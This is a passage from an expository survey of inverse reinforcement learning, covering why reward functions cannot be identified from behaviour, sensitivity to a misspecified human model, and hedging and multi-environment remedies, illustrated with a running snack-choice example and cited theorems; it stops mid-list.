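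The observer could avoid this mistake by attaching the 9 to arriving at the sofa instead of to setting off. But rewards that depend on the outcome are ambiguous in another way, as Skalse and Abate (2022) explain in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Behaviour depends only on the average reward over an action's possible outcomes, so an outcome that never happened could have any reward. They show that none of the standard human models, even when correct, can guarantee the best policy once the environment's dynamics or the discount factor changes. Only a change of starting state is always safe. This weakens one of the original arguments for IRL, that a reward function should still apply in a city the driver has never visited, although extra data or assumptions can remove the ambiguity.

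### How one overlooked temptation reverses the answer

Now suppose that the model of Ana is wrong. The crisps beside the sofa tempt her, which adds 2 units to their pull when she chooses but nothing to how good they are for her. She still takes them on 8 evenings out of 10. With β = 1,

r(crisps) − r(fruit) + 2 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39,

so the difference in reward is −0.61, and she prefers fruit. An observer who leaves out the temptation concludes from the same evenings that she prefers crisps by 1.39. Any temptation stronger than 1.39 reverses the answer.

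This error is realistic because the observer has the right discount factor, the right β and the right general form of the model, and has missed only one ordinary bias.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each standard model of the human can tolerate. They consider unlimited data from a person who uses one planner, analyzed by a method that assumes a different one. Their weaker test requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stronger test requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

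If the human departs from perfect optimality in any way, a method that assumes it is not guaranteed to pass either test. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality passes the weak test for anyone who takes every action at least some of the time and takes the best action most often in each state, however erratic they are otherwise. The tempted Ana doesn't qualify because she most often chooses the worse action. On the strong test, the Boltzmann model still passes if β is wrong, but not if it has any other error. Maximum causal entropy, the version of maximum-entropy IRL for environments that involve chance, likewise passes the strong test only when its sole error is the weight on randomness.

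None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor, because of potential shaping. Suppose Ana can walk straight home or stop at a shop on the way. Suppose also that her reward for entering the shop rises by 900 and her reward for leaving it falls by 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, because 1,000 one step later counts for 900. With a discount factor of 0.89, it counts for 890, so the changes make the detour worth 10 more. An observer who assumes 0.9 cannot tell whether Ana's reward function includes these changes. If her discount factor is actually 0.89, the changes could determine whether she should stop at the shop.

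*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had presumed that it would, but they left the question open. The 2024 paper uses a distance that is 0 for reward functions that rank all policies the same way, 1 for those that rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward function can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated one would be. Skalse and Abate also note that published estimates of how fast people discount the future cover a fairly large range, so real errors in the discount factor may well exceed 0.01.

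The same holds for small errors about how the environment works. One of their examples is a slippery grid, on which a step to the right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes, while another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so a step to the right is equally attractive under either. If the ground is not slippery, the step always goes straight, which earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the negative result about dynamics to any policy that follows from the optimal Q-values.

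Another theorem shows that even a tiny error in the predicted behaviour itself can reverse the inferred preference, because someone who slightly prefers crisps behaves almost exactly like someone who slightly prefers fruit. Ruling out very small reward functions does not help, because adding a large potential can make a reward function large without affecting any choice. The mistake does Ana little harm if she barely cares which snack she gets, but it could do her a lot of harm if she cares a lot and chooses carelessly. We cannot tell which is the case from her choices between the snacks.

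### People who change their minds as rewards get closer

All of these models discount the future exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), fits people better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the benefit afterwards 30. With k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

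Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. For people who discount in any other way, Skalse and Abate prove that IRL generally cannot learn enough about the reward function to identify the best policy, even when the assumed model of the human is correct. Under exponential discounting, the remaining ambiguity was harmless as long as nothing changed, but here it matters even when nothing changes. Somebody also has to decide what "best" means for a person who wants to exercise when joining a gym but wants to go home when the time comes.

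### A more hopeful theorem

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether better models of people reliably lead to better inferences. Their first theorem, which covers tasks with continuous actions such as how hard to press a pedal, suggests that they do not. They measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the assumed model predicts a person's choices perfectly and grows as the predictions get worse. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who is arbitrarily close to the model by this measure and whose most likely actions are the demonstrated ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

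Their example amounts to someone setting a dial between 0 and 1. An unknown number θ, also between 0 and 1, describes the person's taste, with higher values favouring higher settings. The observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, sees the person choose 1, and infers that θ is about 1. But when θ is below 0.001, this person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a minute interval around 1, so θ may be close to 0.

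The model error stays small because the interval can be arbitrarily narrow. If it is a trillionth wide, the person's action falls in it less than once in a thousand tries. The observer goes wrong only after seeing an action the person rarely takes, and a larger sample would normally correct the mistake. The theorem covers larger samples by putting a quirk around every observed action, but a person with all those quirks would almost never produce that sample. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice.

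Their second theorem rules out such quirks and gives a guarantee:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The average is over the states that the person visits, and the divergence is measured at the person's true reward. The condition is strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, must curve downward with a curvature of at least c, both in the assumed model and in the person's real behaviour. So once an increase in θ has made an action less likely, a further increase cannot make it more likely again.

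With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing how well the inferred θ and the true θ fit the data under the assumed model. The inferred θ fits best, and the true θ falls short by at most the KL divergence. If the fit is sufficiently curved as a function of θ, a small shortfall means that the true θ is close to the inferred θ.

Quite natural behaviour can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a task on a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Meeting the condition does not ensure a useful answer either. Ana's example meets it if her possible preferences lie within a fixed range, but the observer still infers the opposite of her preference. For someone who prefers fruit by 0.61, the Boltzmann model predicts crisps on about 35 evenings in 100, whereas Ana takes them on 80. The bound allows a large error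 because the model's predictions are so far from her behaviour. It guarantees only that the error will shrink towards zero if the model keeps improving.

The bound can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount factor. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, that limit is 500, before it is multiplied by 2/c to bound the squared error. In their gridworlds, θ lies between 1 and 4, so the squared error cannot exceed 9.

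### Experiments with simulated and real pilots

The experiments gave better results than such a loose bound guarantees. In three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares, a simulated agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Its moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. The observer had to infer the value of the goal from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues gave the agent biases by changing one part of the value calculation, as *Human irrationality* does. Some agents underestimated the risk of going astray and others discounted the future too steeply. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

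They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the unknown was the landing pad's horizontal position. The simulated pilots either misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly. The researchers drew ten samples of 10,000 observations each.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players' combined flights and treated it as the true human policy. They started the observer with a model of near-optimal flying and mixed in more and more of the human policy. The estimate of the pad's location improved as the model improved, and a small model error never produced a terrible estimate.

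This is encouraging, but the tests were fairly easy. In each, the observer had to infer only one number and already knew the rest of the reward function. Mixing in the correct human policy is also an unusually smooth way to improve a model. A psychologist who replaces one theory of temptation with another may predict some choices better and others worse.

### Whether the worst cases are typical

The two groups' theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data would single out one reward function if the model were right. This assumption rules out potential shaping, which Skalse and Abate's examples need. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues never establish when log-concavity should hold. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two reward functions can have nearly equal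 parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders.

The objections are fair, but Skalse and Abate's own results describe only the worst case. A model fails their tests if it goes wrong on a single pair of reward functions, even if it works for almost all others. In the shop example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor matters only because the rewards of 900 and −1,000 almost cancel. Few people have such preferences, and a method that favours small or simple reward functions would not infer them. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards, or judging some more probable than others, could avoid some of the failures.

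So disasters from tiny errors are probably rare when a few known features determine the reward, as in many narrow tasks. They are harder to dismiss for ambitious value learning, where nobody knows the right features and a flexible reward function can contain many offsetting terms. But the example of Ana and temptation seems a better guide to what usually goes wrong, because it can happen with an ordinary reward function and a moderate bias that is always in the same direction.

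### Hedging over every reward that fits

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping every reward function that fits the data, whereas most methods pick one and treat it as true. For each possible decision, the proposed method finds the compatible reward function under which that decision would turn out worst. It then chooses the decision whose worst case is least bad and calculates how bad that case would be.

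They tested it on a toy problem in which a simulated person, Alice, likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. The task was to estimate how much more she would like a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true value was 0.39. One demonstration and five comparisons left every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so they did not determine which policy she preferred. The method's estimate was 0.20, the midpoint of that range, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary compatible reward function could have led to an error of 1.64.

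The method can also work with a weaker model of the person, such as one that assumes only that a demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best by no more than a stated amount. The same approach helps with Ana. If the observer allows that temptation might add anything from 0 to 2 units, her preference for crisps lies between −0.61 and 1.39. Buying crisps on about 69 per cent of evenings then limits the average loss to 0.43 an evening, compared with up to 0.61 for always buying crisps and up to 1.39 for always buying fruit.

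These guarantees hold only if the true reward function is among the compatible ones, and a wrong model of the person can exclude it. If temptation actually adds 4 units, Ana prefers fruit by 2.61 units. If a machine then buys crisps on 69 per cent of evenings, she loses about 1.81 units an evening on average, more than four times the calculated worst-case loss.

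## Theorems on which assumptions make preferences recoverable

Hedging over every reward function compatible with an agent's choices gives vague advice when those functions differ widely. To narrow the set, an observer needs information or assumptions beyond the observed choices, and theorists have proved what several such additions achieve. Some determine the reward function almost completely if the observer already knows the planner, which is how the agent turns rewards into choices. Others allow for unknown kinds of mistakes by the agent but recover much less about the reward function.

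### A reward known in advance

Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor. The anchor is typically doing nothing or leaving things as they are, and its reward is often assumed to be zero.

Counting the unknowns suggests why this is enough. With S states and A actions in each, there are S × A rewards to find. The policy supplies only S × (A − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The anchors supply the missing S. Rawat and Rust explain that every other reward then follows from the policy if the observer also knows the discount factor and what the person believes about the effects of each action. Economists usually take the discount factor as given and assume that people's beliefs are correct.

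There are four rewards to infer in Ana's flat, but her behaviour gives only two numbers. If the observer also knows that staying in the kitchen is worth 0 to her and staying on the sofa is worth 1, the only compatible reward function is the correct one, the sitting reward. But an economist might well count staying put as doing nothing and give it a reward of 0 in both places. The only compatible reward function is then the shaped one, which would lead a machine to keep the kitchen door locked.

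Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor fits the observed behaviour perfectly, and the error shows up only when someone predicts behaviour in a changed environment.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the idea to cases where nobody knows the reward of any single action. The observer instead knows the average reward of a reference policy μ in each state:

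Σ μ(a|s)·r(s, a) = g(s), summed over the actions a.

If g is zero everywhere, μ is a policy with zero expected reward. In medicine, μ could be standard care and g could come from past patients' outcomes.

The calculation has two steps. The observer first estimates the policy π and treats log π(a|s) as a provisional reward. This always fits, because applying the Boltzmann formula to it gives back the observed probabilities. The observer then works out Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a and following μ afterwards, when each step pays log π − g. The recovered reward is

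r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′|s)·Q(s, a′) + g(s).

The provisional reward fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so the method returns an answer even for people whose planner differs from the assumed one. An anchor removes the ambiguity that remains when the assumed planner is right, but it doesn't correct the error from assuming the wrong planner. For example, even if the observer correctly anchors fruit at 0, the tempted Ana appears to value crisps at 1.39 instead of −0.61.

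Choices cannot test an anchor, since every candidate anchor fits them equally well, but a separate record of outcomes could. In a simulation with 20 actions, *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* combined 2,500 behaviour records with a second set that contained outcomes but no actions. With 5,000 outcome records, the mean squared error in the rewards was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the same method using a correct zero anchor. With 100 outcome records, there was no clear gain. For real people, the second set might be their satisfaction ratings, and the observer would have to assume that the ratings measure what they care about.

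### The same person in different environments

The locked kitchen door can also help the observer. Suppose β is 1 and Ana is in the kitchen with the door locked. Under the correct reward function, she gains nothing by staying or by trying the door, so she does each about half the time. Under the shaped one, every attempt gives a reward of 9, so she would try the door about 8,100 times for each time she stayed. A few minutes of watching would be enough to tell which function is correct. Observing her in both the open flat and the locked one determines all four of her rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them that affects no decision.

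The general result holds because the term that potential shaping adds, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), depends on the transition probabilities. A false reward function fits the behaviour in two environments only if it differs from the true one by a term of this form in each, possibly with different potentials. If the environments differ enough, only constant potentials satisfy both conditions. Rawat and Rust report that Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments identify the reward function up to a constant. Repainting the flat would not help, because it leaves the transition probabilities unchanged.

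Demonstrations take time, so the observer's choice of environments matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give a method for choosing them. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward function. It then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known β.

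Their theorem shows that the loss from acting on the inferred reward function, in the available environment where it performs worst, falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. After the first phase, this rate does not depend on the number of available environments. Environments outside the set may have a further error from parts of the reward function that none of the available environments could reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce this error.

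In one experiment, a simulated expert looked for three goals of unknown value in 100 random mazes. A version of the method that chose mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal, because an expert with no goal to reach wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is worth more than another. The theorem does not cover this version, which skips the first phase. The version with the first phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations. In a separate test on 1,000 new environments, active choice reduced the worst loss by about a third when the training environments differed unevenly, but by less than a tenth when they were all about equally different.

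Villin and colleagues can allow for an imperfect expert, but this adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. If the planner is completely unknown, more environments do not help. A planner can take the environment as an input along with the reward function, so the indifferent planner can return whatever Ana does in both the open flat and the locked one. The sign-flipped explanation also remains possible, since it matches the original one in every environment.

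Observing her in different flats also doesn't reveal an ordinary bias if the temptation is equally strong in all of them, because the observer infers the same false preference each time. Moving the crisps to a high shelf helps only if the observer already assumes that her taste for them does not depend on where they are.

Even so, several environments can reveal that the assumed planner is wrong, which an anchor cannot do. In the open flat alone, some reward function fits almost anything Ana does. The two flats together give four numbers, one for each room in each flat, but her rewards have only three unknowns once the constant is set aside, so the fourth number serves as a check. If no reward function fits both flats, either the assumed planner is wrong or her tastes changed between them. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the planner is right, because a temptation that is the same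 everywhere would also pass.

### People who are still learning

All of this assumes that the person's policy stays the same. But someone new to a film service tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, and an observer who assumes the early choices are expert will misread them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study this problem in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). In their setting, the learner acts, receives a reward and adjusts, while the observer sees only the actions and must guess the rewards at every step.

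In one version, they assume only that the learner's mistakes become negligible on average. Over T steps, the learner's total regret is at most f(T):

maxₐ Σ R(a) − Σ R(aₜ) ≤ f(T), where f(T)/T approaches 0.

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and both sums run over all T steps. The observer can guess that the best action is whichever one the learner took last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 + f(T), because the observer makes an arbitrary first guess and then repeats the learner's choices one step late. With |S| states, the observer does this separately in each state, and the bound becomes |S| + f(T).

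The observer cannot count on learning anything more. Suppose Ana takes crisps every evening from the start. Crisps and fruit may be worth 0.5 each to her, or crisps may be worth 1 and fruit 0. She behaves identically and has no regret in either case. Because the two possibilities differ by 0.5 for each snack, any series of guesses over T evenings has a total error of at least 0.25T in one of them. No method can therefore guarantee that the average error will shrink, however long the observer watches. The example is extreme because Ana is right from the first evening and has nothing to learn. Someone who kept returning to fruit before giving it up might show roughly how much worse it was, but the assumption of vanishing average regret does not guarantee this.

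A learner who never stops making random mistakes reveals more. In the other version, the learner applies the Boltzmann formula to a current estimate of the rewards, and this estimate approaches the truth. The sum of the estimate's errors over T steps is at most f(T), where f grows no faster than some power of T below 1. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and runs the formula backwards:

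Rₜ(a) = (1/β)·[log pₜ(a) − the average of log pₜ over all actions] + a known constant,

where pₜ(a) is the share of earlier steps on which the learner took action a.

Suppose Ana is new to both snacks. She picks each half the time for 20 evenings, then takes crisps 80 per cent of the time. With β = 1, her true preference for crisps is 1.39. After 100 evenings she has taken crisps about 74 per cent of the time, and the observer's estimate is 1.05. After 1,000 evenings the share is about 79.4 per cent and the estimate is 1.35. The estimate gets closer to her true preference because her early mistakes make up a smaller share of the data.

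Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total error is at most

(2/β) Σ (1/κₜ)·√(2 log(2A(T − 1)/δ)/(t − 1)) + Σ (1/κₜ)·f(t − 1)/(t − 1).

A is the number of actions, and the sums start once the learner has tried every action. The first sum comes from chance variation in the learner's choices and the second from the learner's own errors. If f grows like √T and κₜ does not approach zero, the total error grows only like √(T log T), so the average error per step approaches zero.

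κₜ is the probability of the rarest action, taken as the smaller of its observed share and its eventual probability. An action the learner takes once in a thousand steps therefore multiplies the bound by about a thousand. People who rarely choose badly are hard to learn from because they give little evidence about how bad the alternatives are.

The observer also has to know β and the sum of the rewards, which fixes their absolute level. With several states, the guarantee covers Q-values instead of rewards, and it gives less weight to states the learner seldom visits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality does not really describe a person with limited abilities, since being exactly Boltzmann-rational would require perfect knowledge of the rewards.

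Neither version covers the case where Ana is tempted. She prefers fruit by 0.61 but takes crisps on 8 evenings out of 10, so she loses an average of 0.49 an evening for as long as the temptation lasts. An observer could see that her choices had become stable, but not whether they were the best ones for her.

### Making an option fail on purpose

A person can also form wrong beliefs by misjudging outcomes. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer could detect this. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among options, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. The user chooses by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one plausible success rate for each option from a range of beliefs about it, then picking the option with the highest draw. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

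A user with a static bias registers a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability m then appears to succeed with probability

n = u·m + v·(1 − m).

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user's choices have the same distribution as those of an unbiased user in a world where the true success rates are n. Both register the same pattern of outcomes, so they form the same beliefs and choose the same way at every step.

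Suppose fruit satisfies Ana 70 per cent of the time and crisps 40 per cent. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, fruit appears to satisfy her 45 per cent of the time and crisps 60 per cent, so she comes to favour crisps. Someone whom crisps really satisfy more often would make the same choices. If an observer starts with even odds between the two explanations, her choices never change those odds. In the simulations, classifiers trained on 10,000 histories of each kind, each with up to 800 choices, identified the biased users about half the time, no better than guessing.

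The result depends on the observer not seeing the outcomes. In the same simulations, an observer who saw the outcomes could tell the two kinds of user apart. Many real systems lack this information. A video service, for example, records what someone watched but often not whether they enjoyed it.

The set-up also makes the normative assumption that the outcome itself matters, not how the user perceives it. This is reasonable for a medicine that either cures an infection or doesn't, but less clearly so for a snack, because if Ana sincerely feels satisfied, it is hard to say what she has got wrong.

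Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the more confident the user is that an option is good, the less likely they are to register its failures. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the user's starting beliefs, such a user has some chance of sticking with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, the biased users had lost 17 times as much as the unbiased ones after 1,000 choices.

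An observer who can make an option fail can use this dependence on belief to test whether a user mistakes failures for successes. Suppose a user's beliefs about an option are equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so the user expects it to succeed 5/6 of the time. The observer then makes the option fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user now expects it to succeed 5 times in 22, or 23 per cent of the time, and will probably switch to something else. A user who has mistaken every failure for a success expects it to succeed 21 times in 22 and will keep choosing it.

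Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of failures can bring the chance of a wrong verdict below any chosen level if the biased user is confident enough at the start. In their simulations, 16 rounds separated the two groups by 90 per cent, although the theorem's general formula required 260. In another test, users chose freely and the option failed only when they picked it. This took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced an average of 9.6 failures instead of 16.1.

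These results are for a very strong bias. With the settings that Biechy and colleagues used, the biased user at first notices only about one failure in 3,600. People with ordinary confirmation bias presumably notice far more. The test also worked for some weaker biases that the theorem does not cover, but the two groups became harder to separate as the bias weakened.

If v is 0, no schedule of forced failures can detect a static bias, because the user never mistakes a failure for a success, and biased and unbiased users therefore register forced failures in the same way. If v is above 0, forced failures provide some evidence, but nobody has proved how much. It is also an open question whether just watching the user could expose confirmation bias. A successful test shows only that the user has this bias, so the observer still has to work out what the user would want without it.

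Such tests also burden people. To test Ana, a machine might have to give her 16 stale bags of crisps in a row. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for everyday use and want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. They recommend tests with consenting people, low stakes and evidence that participants can check. They have not tried the method on people, who might abandon an option out of annoyance or distrust, or stay with it because they rightly suspect that the failures are not typical.

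### Demonstrators who are never optimal

An observer who cannot say what kind of mistakes people make may still be able to say how much the mistakes cost them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use only this information. For each demonstrator k, the observer states a bound εₖ and keeps the reward functions R for which

(best possible score under R) − (demonstrator k's score under R) ≤ εₖ.

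The score is a discounted average of the reward per step. Rewards are never negative and add up to 1, which fixes the scale. The observer keeps only the reward functions that satisfy the condition for every demonstrator.

This approach can handle the tempted Ana without a theory of temptation. Suppose the observer knows only that she loses at most 0.5 an evening on average, in the units of the earlier examples. She takes crisps on 80 per cent of evenings. If she prefers crisps, her average loss is 20 per cent of the strength of that preference, which can therefore be at most 2.5. If she prefers fruit, her average loss is 80 per cent of the strength of that preference, which can be at most 0.625. Her true preference, 0.61 in favour of fruit, is within this range, but the observer still cannot tell which snack a machine should buy.

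Adding demonstrators can narrow the range but never widen it. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator will narrow it if their bound is below α/Z, where α is the share of time they spend on state-action pairs that nobody has shown before, and Z is the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators have shown. If Z is 100 and α is 20 per cent, a bound below 0.002 is enough. This is strict, but less so than it sounds, because the average reward on this scale is also below 0.01.

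If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their bounds are small, the true best policy is close to optimal under every remaining reward function. A more surprising theorem needs no near-optimal demonstrator, because poor demonstrators can also help rule out wrong reward functions. It requires that, under each seriously wrong reward function, the true best policy still beats some demonstrator by a wide enough margin. Suppose that under a wrong reward function the true best policy falls 0.06 short of the best possible score, and a demonstrator with a bound of 0.20 scores 0.16 less than that policy. The demonstrator then falls 0.22 short, which exceeds its bound, so the observer can reject that reward function.

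Without this kind of coverage, bounds can fail to determine the sign of a preference. Suppose a journey has two junctions, and the correct turn at each is worth 5 points. One driver gets only the first junction right and another only the second, and the observer knows that each loses at most 5 points. If the correct and wrong turns were swapped, each driver would still lose exactly 5. The observer could rule out the swap if they knew that a third driver, who takes the wrong turn at both junctions, does worse than these two. Kim and colleagues use this kind of information to choose one reward function from the remaining set, picking the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse.

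They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the inferred reward function, the true best policy fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats the demonstrators' common mistakes as things they want. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A small language model trained with the new method on all five demonstrators ranked a perfect answer above a slightly flawed one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

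In the grid experiment, the researchers set every bound to 0.1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the true bounds may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on a validation test. This makes sense for arithmetic, where someone can check the answers, but a person's values come with no answers to check against. Anyone who could say how much Ana loses through her mistakes would already know a good deal about what she wants.

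### Strength and testability

The results that recover numerical rewards all assume a specific model of how the person makes mistakes. The assumptions of bounded losses and vanishing regret don't include such a model, and they yield only a range of reward functions or the best action. Both assumptions are about competence, much like Kosoy's requirement that people be good at getting what they want, and an observer cannot verify either without an independent measure of the reward.

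The table lists the assumptions from weakest to strongest. The order is partly a judgement, because most of the assumptions do not imply one another. The two exceptions are that vanishing regret implies that average losses eventually fall below any bound, and that being Boltzmann-rational from the start is a special case of becoming so. The last column ranks the assumptions by how easy they are to test on real people, with 1 the easiest.

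| Assumption | What the observer can recover | Mistakes it allows | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each demonstrator loses at most a stated amount | A set of reward functions | Any, up to the stated cost | 5: only where someone can measure success independently |
| The learner's average regret vanishes | The best action in each state | Any that fade with experience | 6: needs the rewards themselves, over a long period |
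| The person is Boltzmann-rational, with the same rewards in several environments | Rewards, up to a constant | Random ones | 1: behaviour across environments can contradict it |
| The learner becomes Boltzmann-rational, with β and the sum of the rewards known | Rewards, or Q-values if there are several states | Random ones, and early errors about the rewards | 3: an observer can see choices settle, but not whether they settle on the truth |
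| The person is Boltzmann-rational from the start, with a known anchor | Every reward, if β is known | Random ones | 4: needs a separate record of how good the outcomes were |
| The user follows Thompson sampling and has either a strong confirmation bias or none | Whether the user has the bias | Only the specified bias | 2: volunteers could take part in low-stakes trials with known outcomes |

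## Philosophical and economic arguments about relying on value judgements

IRL needs assumptions that behaviour cannot confirm, but this is a defect only if some other way of understanding people avoids them. Philosophers and economists faced versions of this problem long before 2018, and several concluded that no approach avoids it. Other critics doubt that people have a reward function at all.

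### Facts about choices and judgements about welfare

Mindermann and Armstrong present their theorem as an instance of an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume held that facts about how things are never imply, on their own, how things ought to be. In their reading, Ana's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". They also put the point in terms of probability:

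P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p), summed over the planners p.

The left-hand side is the probability of Ana's behaviour if R is her reward function. An observer needs this number to learn anything from watching her, and cannot compute it without P(p), the probability of each planner before any evidence. Suppose she takes crisps every evening, and two observers consider only a rational planner and a habitual one that always picks crisps. Both start with even odds on whether she prefers crisps. If one gives the habitual planner a probability of 10 per cent and the other gives it 90 per cent, the first will end up with odds of 10 to 1 that she prefers crisps and the second with odds of 10 to 9. Watching her take crisps for another year would not bring their odds any closer.

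The comparison with Hume conflates two problems. The first is finding out what Ana wants, which is hard to establish from outside but is arguably a fact about her psychology, not an "ought". The second is deciding which of her wants a machine should serve, and this is where Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" applies. Her craving for crisps and her plan to eat better may both be real, and even complete knowledge of her brain would not settle which should take priority. IRL makes the two problems easy to confuse because the same reward function is meant to explain her behaviour and to determine what a machine should do for her.

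*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) extends Hume's argument to every method that learns values from data about people. A choice may reflect a deep ethical commitment, a whim, pressure to conform or a misunderstanding, and the record of it is the same in each case. If the data only fills in the details of a framework chosen in advance, such as the assumption that people have a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, Spizzirri argues that the choice of framework is then the normative commitment. That is correct, but people also have to make such commitments when they interpret one another.

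### What the poker players take for granted

Mindermann and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens. The chance of that is 1 in 990 if his cards are random, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding, which leads to a showdown for the money. She may be trusting the odds and trying to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big.

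Asking her may not help, because people have strong motives to lie about both attraction and poker strategy, as *Poker example: not deducing someone's preferences* points out in an earlier version of the case. Her play in other hands may not help either. If she wanted Bob, she might have played to win all evening so that his final victory felt worth having.

In practice, a friend of Alice's could probably tell whether she wants love or money from how she responds to Bob's flirting, or from what she does after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong accepts this in *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, but argues that the friend is already relying on many assumptions. A being could want love and yet act, in every situation, exactly like a person who wants money. This seems absurd only because it does not fit the way people model each other. Most people agree, for instance, that alcohol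 makes people less rational. Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because a machine could use the assumptions that people already share.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* suggests three ways to get at these shared assumptions. Researchers could look directly at the models in people's heads. They could use regret and surprise, which show that an outcome differed from what the person expected. Or researchers could trust what people say when they have little reason to lie, such as when a relaxed, sober person confides in a computer. If Ana regrets the crisps every morning, that is evidence for the habit explanation, provided the observer assumes regret indicates a mistake.

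A commenter on the essay about non-human Alice objected that the assumptions people use to interpret each other are also hidden in their heads, so the same theorem applies to inferring them from behaviour. People can also misjudge what others want, and a machine that copied their judgements would copy the errors. Armstrong conceded that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the preferences, but replied that the theorem does not cover an observer who can look inside the brain. The commenter doubted that neuroscientists could do this within ten years, but was more optimistic about this approach than any other way to learn values.

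### Reading goals from the inside

Looking at Alice's internal workings would clearly help if she were a computer program. Mindermann and Armstrong describe two such programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both call in this hand, but the first seems to be trying to win and the second to lose.

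Armstrong uses a similar idea to argue that a short normative assumption can pick out a very complex reward function. Imagine a scanner, itself a short program, that searches the code of an agent for three things:

- a part that takes the history so far and returns a number;
- a part that takes the first part and the history and returns an action;
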